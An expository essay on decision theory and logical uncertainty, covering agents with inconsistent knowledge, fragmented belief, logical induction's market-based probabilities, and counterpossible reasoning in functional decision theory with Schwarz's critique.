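A program's output can be determined and still be a bad choice, because the quality of a choice depends on the payoffs. This distinction came up in the LessWrong discussion *Can anyone explain to me why CDT two boxes*, where the original poster had concluded that a causal decision theorist does not really play Newcomb's game. One objection was that a causal decision algorithm in a simulator of the problem "will do something", which means it is playing the game, though perhaps not well.

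A consistent theory does not guarantee a good choice, as the five-and-ten problem showed. An agent with an inconsistent theory can still choose well, as in the last row of the table.

An agent with inconsistent knowledge loses the guarantee that it will receive the payoff it has proved for its action. The inconsistent agent in the example proved that action 1 yields 10, took action 1 and got 5.

Its choice also doesn't depend on the actual payoffs. If a programmer swapped them, so that action 1 yielded 10 and action 2 yielded 5, an agent reasoning in PA alone would switch from action 2 to action 1. The inconsistent agent would still record a payoff of 10 for both actions and return 1. It would get the higher payoff this time, but only because the tie-breaking rule happened to favour the better action. Its knowledge can reasonably be called useless, because the theory proves both correct and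 incorrect payoffs and the agent can't tell them apart.

### Is inconsistent knowledge always useless?

Most people have some contradictory beliefs and can still carry out everyday plans, such as catching a train. Philosophers and logicians have explained this in several ways, each of which changes an assumption in the example. The agent in that example reasoned classically, put all its beliefs in one theory and acted on whatever it could derive.

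#### Keeping a contradiction from spreading

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that answers questions using reports from several sources, any of which may be mistaken. For each basic statement, the computer records whether any source has reported it as true and whether any source has reported it as false, so there are four possible entries: true only, false only, both and neither.

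Suppose one technician reports that the program for the last digit returns 3, and another reports that it does not. The computer marks "the program returns 3" as both true and false. It has no information about whether a certain box is full, so it marks "the box is full" as neither. In classical logic, the two reports would prove that the box is full, by the principle of explosion. The first report implies that the program returns 3 or the box is full, and the second report rules out the first alternative, which leaves the second.

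Belnap's logic allows the first step, because an "or" statement counts as told true when either side does. It does not allow the second step. Neither technician has said anything about the box, so the "or" statement counts as told true only because the statement about the program does, and the second technician denies that same statement.

An agent with this logic could keep its conflicting reports about the last digit and still work out from the world's code that action 2 has the higher payoff. But it would have to give up a rule of inference that people use all the time, which is that if one of two things is true and the first is not, the second is. The logic is also less helpful when the conflict is about the payoffs themselves. If one source says that action 2 has a payoff of 10 and another denies it, the computer can report the disagreement, but an agent still needs some way to decide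 which source to act on.

#### Dividing beliefs into fragments

The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1982 that a person can keep classical logic if her beliefs are divided. For example, he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs cannot all be true, but different parts of his system of beliefs guided him in different situations, and each part was consistent.

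Explosion requires both halves of a contradiction as premises, so it cannot occur within a consistent fragment. Lewis could use his belief about the street to work out which way to walk, and could draw every classical consequence of that belief, without concluding that he lived in Paris. When he noticed the conflict, he corrected his beliefs.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) developed this idea, which they credit to Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, into a theory of choice. They represent an agent's state of mind by an "access table". Each row pairs a type of situation with the probabilities that guide the agent in it. The probabilities in any one row obey the usual rules, but different rows can disagree. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to the row for its current situation.

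Elga and Rayo's simplest example is a crossword puzzle with four blanks followed by M and T. One solver fills in "dreamt". Another leaves the squares empty, although she knows the word, can spell it, and would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT. Elga and Rayo say that both solvers have the information, but the second cannot access it to fill in the blanks. A single list of her beliefs would either include the spelling or omit it, so it could not show that she can use the information for one task but not the other.

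The table also lets them require some logical competence without requiring logical omniscience. It seems reasonable to require people to respect obvious implications, such as that "it is sunny and windy" is no more probable than "it is sunny". With only one set of probabilities, however, these requirements add up. If A obviously implies B, and B obviously implies C, then B must be at least as probable as A, and C at least as probable as B, so C must be at least as probable as A. A long proof is a chain of such steps, so anyone who respected every obvious implication would also respect the conclusions of long and difficult proofs.

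Elga and Rayo instead require the agent to respect an obvious implication in the rows where it is attending to the statements involved. Thinking then means moving from one situation to another and adding what is obvious in each to the rest of the table. They illustrate this with Dr Watson, to whom an associate of Professor Moriarty offers a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

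((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson does not see this at a glance. If he gives it a probability above 5 per cent, the bet looks attractive. He decides to think first, and looks at the part before the middle "and". "S and not W" is true only when S is true, so this whole part is true exactly when S is. The part after the middle "and" is true exactly when W is true and S is not. The two parts can't both be true, so by checking each in turn, Watson can learn that the sentence is never true and keep his £5.

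The theory also covers people who work with an inconsistent system without knowing it. In a letter of 1902, Bertrand Russell told Gottlob Frege that his axioms for mathematics were inconsistent. Until then Frege had understood his system well and drawn sensible conclusions from it. On Elga and Rayo's account, every obvious consequence of the axioms was available to him in some situation, but the step that led to the contradiction was available only when he was attending to the particular case Russell described. Frege resembled the agent whose contradiction lay beyond its proof limit, except that he missed the contradiction because of where he directed his attention, not because the proof was too long.

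Elga and Rayo consider the objection that their theory turns mathematical mistakes into mistakes about language. The rows of a table assign probabilities to possible worlds, and a false mathematical claim is true in none of them. To represent ignorance of logic, the rows therefore allow for worlds in which words like "and" have nonstandard meanings. But Frege's false belief that every concept has an extension, roughly the set of things that fall under it, was not just a mistake about words. Elga and Rayo reply that a belief belongs to the table as a whole, so Frege could have this one even though no row gave a high probability to an impossible world. The reply keeps each row consistent but makes the link between having a belief and acting on a row less direct.

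#### Drawing fewer conclusions

The logician Rohit Parikh suggests a simpler reason why contradictory beliefs do not ruin people, which is that people fail to draw most of the conclusions that follow from them. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls someone incoherent if she accepts some statements and denies something that follows from them, and incomplete if she only fails to accept something that follows. Someone who accepted both a statement and its negation would have to accept every statement to avoid being incomplete. Parikh's example is a person who believes that all men are equal and that Gandhi and Hitler were men, but not that Gandhi and Hitler were equal. This person is still unlikely to agree that pigs fly.

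Parikh thinks that agents reveal their beliefs mainly through their choices, and he describes two kinds of belief, one of which doesn't require language. A dog that digs for a bone has a plan that works only if there is a bone in that place, so Parikh says the dog believes there is a bone there. In general, an agent with a plan believes whatever is true in all the ordinary circumstances in which the plan would work.

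This definition makes beliefs within a single workable plan consistent, but it implies that someone with an unworkable plan believes everything. Parikh mentions someone who plans to make money by buying high and selling low. There are no circumstances in which this plan would succeed, so every statement is trivially true in all the circumstances in which it would. Explosion therefore returns in such cases, and Parikh's account needs some exception for them.

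His second kind of belief is closer to that of the agents in this literature. A person has a stock of sentences she accepts. When her plan has the form "if the statement is true, do this, otherwise do that", she looks for the statement or its negation in her stock, or tries to derive one of them with the time and ability she has. If she finds neither, she may fall back on a default action that seems safe. She is much like an agent that searches for proofs up to a limit. If her stock is contradictory, she might be able to derive both the statement and its negation, and what she does depends on which she finds first.

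These accounts show that the remark about useless knowledge is too broad. It applies to an agent that combines all its beliefs, reasons classically, and searches far enough for explosion to affect its choice. An agent that blocks explosion, consults only some of its beliefs, or stops reasoning early can get good results from inconsistent information. It may also get bad results, for example if the beliefs it consults are consistent but false, as Lewis's belief about the railway would have been if the railway ran the other way.

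### What "can't be inconsistent" does not cover

A decision cannot be inconsistent if "decision" means the value that a deterministic program returns on one run. The word has other uses, and a program sometimes has no output.

Suppose an agent searches without a limit until it proves a recommendation. If its theory is consistent but too weak to connect the actions with any payoffs, the agent may search forever. If its theory is inconsistent, the agent is certain to decide, because every recommendation has a proof and the search will eventually reach one. A commenter in *My summary of Eliezer’s position on free will* describes a decision that a person has not yet made as something she determines but cannot yet observe, because it lies in her future. If her deliberation never ends, there is no such future decision.

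Decisions can also conflict. Parikh imagines advising a companion to take an umbrella and then going out without one himself. He gets wet if it rains, and his companion is annoyed at carrying an umbrella for nothing if it doesn't. Each choice makes sense under some belief about the weather, but together they lead to a bad result whether or not it rains.

The same can happen with bets. Carol thinks that X and Y each have a probability of 0.3 and that "X or Y" has a probability of 0.8, although it can be at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. At prices that match her probabilities, she will sell three tickets that each pay $10 if they win: one on X for $3, one on Y for $3, and one on neither happening for $2. She collects $8 but has to pay out at least $10, because at least one ticket must win. Parikh points out that nothing prevents her from accepting these bets. He calls her choices incoherent and unwise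 but not inconsistent, because inconsistent choices would be impossible.

For agents with several parts, it may be unclear which part's output counts as the decision. Two copies of a deterministic program return the same value if they receive the same input and both machines work properly. They may return different values if one copy's input places it in the first room and the other's places it in the second. A robot might also have one program for its left wheels and another for its right. If the left program returns "forward" and the right program returns "back", the robot turns on the spot. This is one movement, but neither program returned "turn on the spot". Hanson's question about which program an agent should identify with arises here too, and the determinism of each program doesn't answer it.

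People also use "decision" for the state of having made up one's mind, and such states can conflict as beliefs do. In another of Parikh's examples, someone drives a colleague to the airport for a two-week holiday in Europe, forgets about it, and arranges a meeting three days later that the colleague has to attend. He has planned for the colleague to be in Europe and at the meeting on the same day. If these plans count as decisions, they are inconsistent in the ordinary sense that they cannot both succeed. On the day of the meeting he will still do one thing, such as hold it without the colleague or call it off.

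## Probabilities for outputs not yet computed, 1950 to 2026

An agent that searches for proofs either proves a statement within its limit or learns nothing about it. For unproved statements, Wei Dai and Yudkowsky relied on unspecified subroutines that would estimate how likely a statement is. Such an estimate is a degree of belief about something already fixed. The woman who has the code that computes the last digit of 7 to the power 103, and hasn't noticed a pattern in the powers of 7, might sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, although the program returns 3.

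### A sure loss without a mistake

Suppose she will buy or sell tickets at 10 cents each, where a ticket pays a dollar if the program returns the digit printed on it. A bookmaker who has done the multiplication knows the digit is 3, so he buys a ticket on 3 from her and sells her a ticket on 7. The two prices cancel out and she owes him a dollar, so her loss is certain, as it was with the 50-cent ticket earlier.

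Now suppose she prices the tickets at 15 cents. Anyone can sell her all ten for $1.50 and pay out a dollar on whichever digit comes up, for a sure profit of 50 cents. This bookmaker only needs to know that the program returns a single digit, which she knows too. She could correct the 15-cent prices by thinking for a moment, but she would have to work out something about powers of 7 to correct the 10-cent prices.

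Ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so both sets of prices are incoherent under it. The 10-cent prices break the rule that a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it.

*Logical Induction* traces attempts to loosen this rule back to I. J. Good, who in 1950 suggested a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. Ian Hacking suggested another in 1967. Under proposals like Hacking's, a reasoner need not respect an implication until she has proved it, so the woman could keep her 10-cent prices until she finished the multiplication. But she could also give 7 a probability of 0.9 for no reason, because such proposals do not specify what her probabilities should be before the proof. Leonard Savage, also writing in 1967, wanted a theory that would. If a reasoner knows nothing that bears on a far-off digit of pi, her probability that it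 is a 7 should match the rate at which 7s turn up, about one in ten.

The same difficulty arises in science. Astronomers had long known of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. When general relativity explained it, physicists counted this as strong evidence for the new theory. A perfect Bayesian would have evaluated every possible theory against the anomaly from the start, so no theory could gain support from it later. Daniel Garber named this the problem of old evidence in 1983. He thought a solution to logical omniscience might help, since the physicists had learned a logical fact about what general relativity implies. In 1990 Ellery Eells found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution. Like Hacking, he called for a weaker standard than complete safety from sure losses.

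### Spreading probability over complete theories

Another approach keeps the rules of probability and tries to approximate them. A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. PA is incomplete if it is consistent, but logicians can extend it to a complete theory in many ways. Suppose a reasoner spreads a total weight of 1 over these complete theories. Every theorem of PA then has probability 1, because all these theories contain it, while a statement that PA leaves open can have a probability between 0 and 1.

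Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show how to build such probabilities. They go through all sentences in a fixed order and accept each one unless Peano arithmetic and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case they accept its negation. The result is a complete theory. Different starting assumptions about observable facts give different theories, and a weighted average of several theories gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

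A program cannot carry out this construction directly, because it may never establish that a sentence has no refutation. It can only accept the sentence provisionally and revise its answer if it finds a refutation. The answer for each sentence eventually stops changing, but there is no sign when it has. For example, if "the program returns 7" comes early in the order, the procedure accepts it until a run of that program refutes it. Mercier and colleagues regard such probabilities as useless in practice, because the reasoner does not know at any finite stage how close they are to the limit, or even whether they are too high or too low.

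In 2012, Abram Demski described a computable algorithm whose probabilities are coherent in the limit. *Logical Induction* points out that this is a weak requirement. A reasoner could meet it while giving a probability of 100 per cent to both "this program returns 0 on input 7" and "this program returns 1 on input 7", and correcting itself only once it could run the program, so its probabilities would be useless during the time it needed them.

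Nor can any program compute fully coherent probabilities outright. Mercier and colleagues prove this as follows:

1. Suppose a program could compute, to any desired precision, coherent probabilities that give every theorem of PA probability 1.
2. Go through the sentences in order. For each, choose the sentence or its negation, whichever the program first shows to have a positive probability together with all the earlier choices. At least one of them always does.
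3. The chosen sentences are consistent, include every theorem of PA and settle every statement.
4. So a program could list a complete and consistent extension of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues asked for something even stronger, that a reasoner approach certainty about a general claim as she sees all its instances. Some equations, for example, have no whole-number solution, but Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove this, even though it proves of each particular combination of numbers that it is not a solution. A reasoner who became certain of the general claim from these instances would know a truth that PA cannot prove. Sawin and Demski showed, also in 2013, that no program can even approximate the distribution that Hutter and colleagues defined. Mercier and colleagues show that in arithmetic, a strict form of the requirement that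 Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964 gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0, which leaves no uncertainty to represent.

### Prices, proofs and traders

In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI took up the idea of a weaker standard for bets. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.3.

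- **The deductive process** is a growing list of proved sentences. On day *n* it might contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
- **A trader** is an algorithm that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy fixes how many shares to buy or sell for every possible set of prices, and these amounts must change continuously as the prices change.
- **A plausible world** on day *n* labels every sentence true or false, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every sentence on that day's list true. Before the list contains enough about a program, a plausible world may even have it return two different digits.

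A trader's cash and shares have a definite value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values, over every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. In symbols, where W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) is the value in world W of everything the trader has bought and sold up to day *n*, the set is

{W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) : *n* is any day, and W is any world plausible on day *n*}

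A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 by the end of day 9, and its shares are worthless in the worst plausible world. On day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so ten shares that cost $5 are worth $10. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead. It never risked more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

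A trader can profit from shares even if they never pay out. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 of B at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total, and once the list contains "A or B", they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A trader that could keep doing this forever would exploit the market without buying shares of any provable sentence.

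The bookmaker who won a dollar from the woman's 10-cent prices would not count as exploiting her unless he could keep winning without limit, using a method efficient enough to qualify. But if she repeated the 15-cent mistake for one program after another, a very simple trader could win from her without limit.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The main theorem of *Logical Induction* is that a program can produce such prices for any deductive process. On each day the program works roughly like this:

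1. It takes the next trader from a list that contains every efficiently computable one. To make the list, it pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and cuts each program off at its limit.
2. It gives each trader on the list so far a version with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. It combines all these versions into one large trader, multiplying the trades of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>.
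4. It searches for prices at which the large trader's orders for day *n* would gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars in any world.

The permitted gains are a half, a quarter, an eighth of a dollar and so on, so the large trader never gains more than $1 in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, some version of it with a large enough budget would gain without limit. The large trader would then gain without limit too, because with these weights all the other versions together can lose at most $2. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

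The search in step 4 always succeeds because strategies are continuous. Suppose the combined order for a sentence is to buy 10 × (0.6 − *p*) shares at price *p*, where a negative number means selling. The order is to buy one share at 50 cents and sell one at 70 cents. At 60 cents there is no trade, so nobody gains. If the order is to buy at every price, the program can set the price at a dollar, where a buyer cannot profit. For continuous strategies, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees suitable prices even when orders for one sentence depend on the prices of many others. A strategy that jumped from buying below 60 cents to selling at 60 cents or more would have no price at which it stopped trading.

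### What the prices learn before the proofs arrive

The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could profit for ever by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent. Demski's algorithm was already coherent in the limit, so the more important theorems in *Logical Induction* are about prices before the limit.

A program may return 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though PA cannot prove this in general. For each input *n*, PA can prove that the program returns one of the three, but the proof may require running the program. Even if the run for input *n* doesn't finish until day 10<sup>*n*</sup>, the price on day *n* of "on input *n* the program returns 0, 1 or 2" approaches a dollar as *n* grows. Once the prices reflect this pattern, the sentence about input 50 costs nearly a dollar by day 50, although its proof will not appear until day 10<sup>50</sup>.

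The argument uses a trader that waits until one of these sentences costs less than 90 cents on its own day. It then buys one share, waits for the run to finish, collects a dollar and starts again. It never has more than a dollar at risk and gains at least 10 cents each time, so if the opportunity kept coming back, its gains would have no limit. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other figure below a dollar.

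The prices for the three separate outputs must then also add up to nearly a dollar, even when they don't indicate which output is right. On a given day they might be 50, 30 and 20 cents. If a second program returning 17 makes an output of 2 more likely, and an efficient method can detect this, the prices must also reflect that partial evidence.

Some sequences contain no pattern that an efficient method can find. *Logical Induction* gives the example of the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows far too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the probability that the paper's algorithm assigns to "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 and stays near there until the digit is computed, then moves to 0 or 1. So a probability of 0.1 for a fixed fact is reasonable relative to a limit on computation. It means that no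 efficient method can find a class of similar sentences that are true more or less often than one time in ten.

A reasoner who assigns the right probabilities can still look badly calibrated. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and every sentence in a cluster asserts that the same unpredictable digit of pi is even. The tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, all true or all false. A reasoner is right to give each a probability of 0.5, but if they all turn out true, the great majority of the sentences she has assessed so far will be true. A logical inductor's probabilities approach 0.5 on such a sequence if the digits are hard to predict.

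### Prices for sentences about the prices

Because a program computes the prices, arithmetic can express claims about them, such as "the price of sentence X on day 100 is above 70 cents". The prices of such claims become accurate over time, provided the price each claim describes is not too close to the stated figure.

The qualification matters for sentences that refer to their own price. For example, the sentence for each day *n* could be "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 80 cents", whose truth depends on the price a trader pays for it.

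| Price on the day | The sentence is | A buyer of one share | A seller of one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | true | gains 50 cents | loses 50 cents |
| 79 cents | true | gains 21 cents | loses 21 cents |
| 81 cents | false | loses 81 cents | gains 81 cents |
| 90 cents | false | loses 90 cents | gains 90 cents |

If the price stayed well below 80 cents, buyers would win every time, and if it stayed well above, sellers would. *Logical Induction* proves that the price on day *n* approaches 80 cents, so closely that a trader, whose orders cannot jump at exactly 80, can't tell which side it will fall on. The fraction of these sentences that are true also repeatedly returns to around 80 per cent. At that rate a buyer breaks even, gaining 20 cents on four days out of five and losing 80 cents on the fifth. Bob could defy every prediction of his behaviour because the prediction machine had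 to give him one definite answer, but a price can avoid a systematic error by staying near the point where the sentence changes from true to false.

The price of a sentence today also approaches the market's expectation of its price at a later date, so traders have no predictable drift to exploit.

Proof-searching agents that reasoned in PA could not rule out that their search would find a contradiction. A logical inductor over PA can become confident that such a search will not find one, even without a general proof. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day *n* to "no proof in PA of at most *f*(*n*) symbols ends in a contradiction" approaches 1 if PA is consistent. Its probability for "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, since PA can neither prove nor refute that statement.

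The market's prices come to reflect that a theory is inconsistent, often long before anyone finds the contradiction. Let theory *n* be PA plus the false axiom that 7 to the power 4*n* + 3 ends in 7. Every theory on this list is inconsistent, and the list is easy to compute. The price on day *n* of "theory *n* is inconsistent" approaches a dollar as *n* grows. The same holds for any efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, even if their shortest contradictions are enormously long. An agent that used these prices could come to distrust the kind of axiom that led the agent in the earlier example to take 5 instead of 10, but there is no guarantee that it would do so in time for any particular choice.

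### Incoherent prices from a determined algorithm

A logical inductor's prices on a given day can contradict one another. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a market whose prices do not yet reflect how "and" works for two sentences A and B. On day 17, it might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B alone at 1 cent, although "A and B" cannot be true unless B is. Dividing 0.12 by 0.01, the usual way to calculate the probability of A given B, gives 1,200 per cent. The paper's definition of conditional probability therefore caps such results at 100 per cent.

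A logical inductor still satisfies the definition if someone sets all its prices on day 23 to zero. The same is true of any change confined to finitely many days, because only unlimited gains count as exploitation.

The algorithm is deterministic, so once its deductive process is fixed, the price of 12 cents on day 17 is as much a logical fact as the last digit of 7 to the power 103. The two probabilities contradict each other if we read them as beliefs about A and B, but it is still true that the algorithm priced "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent. What gRR learned about an agent with inconsistent knowledge therefore applies to graded beliefs as well as to theorems.

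An agent that acted on such prices could choose well or badly, depending on how it used them. If it bought B for 1 cent and sold "A and B" for 12 cents on day 17, the other party would lose money whether A and B turned out to be true or false. If the agent took the opposite side of both bets, it would lose money in every case.

### No promise for any particular day

The theorems describe long sequences. If a price approaches a dollar, it eventually stays within any chosen margin of a dollar, but the definition sets no limit on how long this takes. An agent that has to make one decision on day 23 therefore has no guarantee, since a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices on day 23 are replaced with bad ones. The guarantees are more relevant to an agent that faces a long series of similar problems and can learn from the results of earlier ones.

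The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To set each day's prices, it tries candidate price lists one after another until one works, checking each against the possible truth values of every sentence the large trader trades. A stricter limit on the traders would make the algorithm faster, but the prices would miss more patterns. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* adds that how prices change in response to a new proof is hard to follow, so a more principled account of individual updates may still be possible.

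The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about. A person who has a minute to choose between two boxes should spend it on facts about the boxes, but the algorithm assigns probabilities to whatever sentences the traders on its list trade. In 1967 Savage asked for a theory that accounted for the time and effort that thinking takes, and *Logical Induction* states that its algorithm doesn't provide one.

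It also gives up the goal that Hutter and colleagues had pursued. If a program never halts and PA cannot prove this, the price of "this program halts" never falls to zero, however long the program runs. However, for any computable function *f*, the price on day *n* of "this program halts within *f*(*n*) steps" approaches zero. That is enough for most practical purposes, because an agent that needs an answer within a billion steps has no use for one that arrives later.

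### Work of 2026

Mercier and colleagues treat the main problem as open, saying they do not know how to define a computable probability function that learns logically, in a sense that respects how sentences imply one another. They propose looking for a middle ground between a reasoner who knows every theorem and one who ignores logic altogether. For example, one could require only that a reasoner who has learned both A and "A implies B" be certain of B. She would then have to draw single-step conclusions from what she has learned, but would not have to know where a long chain of steps leads. Logical induction also falls between these extremes, but its prices on a given day need not satisfy even this rule and only approach coherence over time.

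*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) measures how incoherent a set of beliefs is at one moment, which logical induction leaves unlimited. It is about language models, but the measure applies to any finite set of probabilities. A trader may buy or sell fractions of shares that add up to at most one share in total. The incoherence of the probabilities is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee whichever statements are true:

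max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*w*</sub> Σ<sub>*φ*</sub> *x*<sub>*φ*</sub> (*w*(*φ*) − *q*(*φ*))

Here *q*(*φ*) is the probability given to statement *φ*, *w*(*φ*) is 1 if *φ* is true in world *w* and 0 if not, and *x*<sub>*φ*</sub> is the number of shares bought, with negative numbers for sales. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6. The trader sells half a share of each, takes in 65 cents and pays out 50, for a sure profit of 15 cents. No other trade guarantees a larger profit, so the incoherence is 0.15, compared with zero for coherent probabilities.

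The paper also requires a model to give a statement the same probability whatever the wording or language of the question. By this standard, differences between the rows of Elga and Rayo's access table would count as incoherence, although under their theory such differences are normal in a limited reasoner. The worlds in the definition obey a known set of logical relations between the statements, so the score depends on which relations the person measuring includes. The woman's ten prices of 10 cents score zero if the only relation included is that the program returns exactly one digit. If the calculation is also included, they score above zero, because the trader can then buy the share on 3 for 10 cents and be sure of a dollar.

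*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, recommends logical induction for games between programs that can read each other's code. FairBot, a program from that literature, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate, but a search that ends without a proof doesn't help it. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the other player's cooperation and adjust it as more proofs came in. This would help Wei Dai's two similar but not identical players, who are unlikely to find a proof that their moves match. But neither could choose a move from that probability alone, because each still needs, for each of her own possible moves, a separate probability that the other will cooperate, and her program rules out one of those moves.

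## Supposing that a fixed output were different (2012 to 2026)

To compare its options, an agent has to suppose that it takes each of them. If the agent is a deterministic program, all but one of these suppositions are logically impossible. A conditional that starts from an impossible supposition is called a counterpossible. An example is "if this program returned 2 ...", said of a program that returns 1.

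In probability theory, supposing something usually means conditioning on it, which is keeping only the possibilities in which it is true and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this fails in a deterministic world, because an accurate enough description of that world gives probability 0 to every action the agent doesn't take, and rescaling would mean dividing by zero. A little randomness makes the calculation possible, but the result can be misleading. Suppose an agent will almost certainly take a poor action, and will take the best one only if a cosmic ray disturbs its hardware. If it conditions on taking the best action, it infers that a cosmic ray has hit it, and it would then pay a large sum to be reset. The calculation counts that sum against the best action, although the action does no damage.

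People can nevertheless reason sensibly about some impossible suppositions. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a shorter version of the same work by Soares and Fallenstein, uses the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. People can imagine how the Internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP, and their reasoning would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. In classical logic, however, the refuted claim would equally imply that the cryptography was safe.

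### Changing a node and searching for proofs

The first of the two attempts starts from Pearl's causal graphs and adds a node for each algorithm. Much as in timeless decision theory, the agent sets the node for its own algorithm to each action in turn and picks the action with the best result.

This method needs a graph, and nobody has a general procedure for drawing one. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm inside another machine, even in disguise or in a different programming language. Finding exact copies would not be enough. Suppose that the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. If the graph lacks the arrow from the agent's algorithm to the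 other player's move, defecting is worth one point more than cooperating, however likely the other player is to cooperate.

The graph must also show how a change in one logical fact affects the others. This is easy to show for a program that calls the agent's code, but not for a player who relies on a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein say it is not at all clear how to define such updates.

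The second attempt, proof search, doesn't need the graph, because proving something about the payoff already involves tracing the connections. Their procedure takes the code of any agent and any world and is meant to find the best action for that agent. It goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and returns the first action that can be proved in Peano Arithmetic (PA) to yield the payoff being considered. This requires a halting oracle, which they accept because their aim is to define a good decision, not to write a practical program.

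Benson-Tilsen showed that trying the highest payoff first protects an agent that runs this procedure on itself, but the procedure can still fail when it assesses another program. Suppose a program always returns "low", and the payoff is 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". PA proves that the program does not return "medium", so by explosion it also proves that if the program returns "medium", the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks "medium" before "high", it selects "medium" as the best action. A definition of good decisions ought to identify what a bad decision-maker should have done, but this one fails to do so because the program's mistake is easy to prove.

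### Functional decision theory

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory, which develops the same idea of choosing the output of an algorithm. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal, which rejected it. He published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

As Schwarz describes it, a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if she took a certain action, while a functional decision theorist asks what would happen if functional decision theory recommended that action. The two theorists choose differently in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. A causal decision theorist takes both. A functional decision theorist takes only the million, because she reasons that if her theory recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably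 have foreseen this and left the second box empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the supposition is a counterpossible, in which a mathematical function returns a different value from the one it actually returns. They do not explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition, and they call this the main open question for the theory.

Schwarz doubts that the gap is easy to fill. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If functional decision theory used suppositions in the same way, anything would follow from supposing that its output were different. For example, if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

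Supposing the impossible output also seems to make the agent's probabilities incoherent. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so she is certain of some statements but gives probability 0 to one of their consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed they could adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preference, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

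He also asks what the agent may hold fixed when she supposes that the theory recommends a different action in this problem. Can she assume that its recommendation in a second problem stays the same? If not, the theory could recommend an action in this problem because of the advantages of taking another action in the second.

To avoid these problems, Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Such agents are possible, so the supposition does not contradict any mathematics. He does not see why Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the agent remain certain that she follows functional decision theory.

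He also objects to the theory's recommendations. He says that someone threatened with ruin unless she pays a blackmailer $1 should pay, but functional decision theory recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. A reader replied in January 2019 that this situation is logically impossible if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, since he would never have approached someone who was going to refuse. To show that ignoring the impossibility leads to contradictions, the reader described a perfect predictor showing a causal decision theorist a full second box. She sees a million dollars in it, but it must be empty because she will take both boxes, and from this one can prove that a million equals zero.

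Schwarz answered that he had meant the predictors to be fallible, so his cases involve nothing impossible. He granted that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he did not accept average performance as the test of a theory of choice. The exchange concerned how to measure success and left his points about counterpossibles unanswered.

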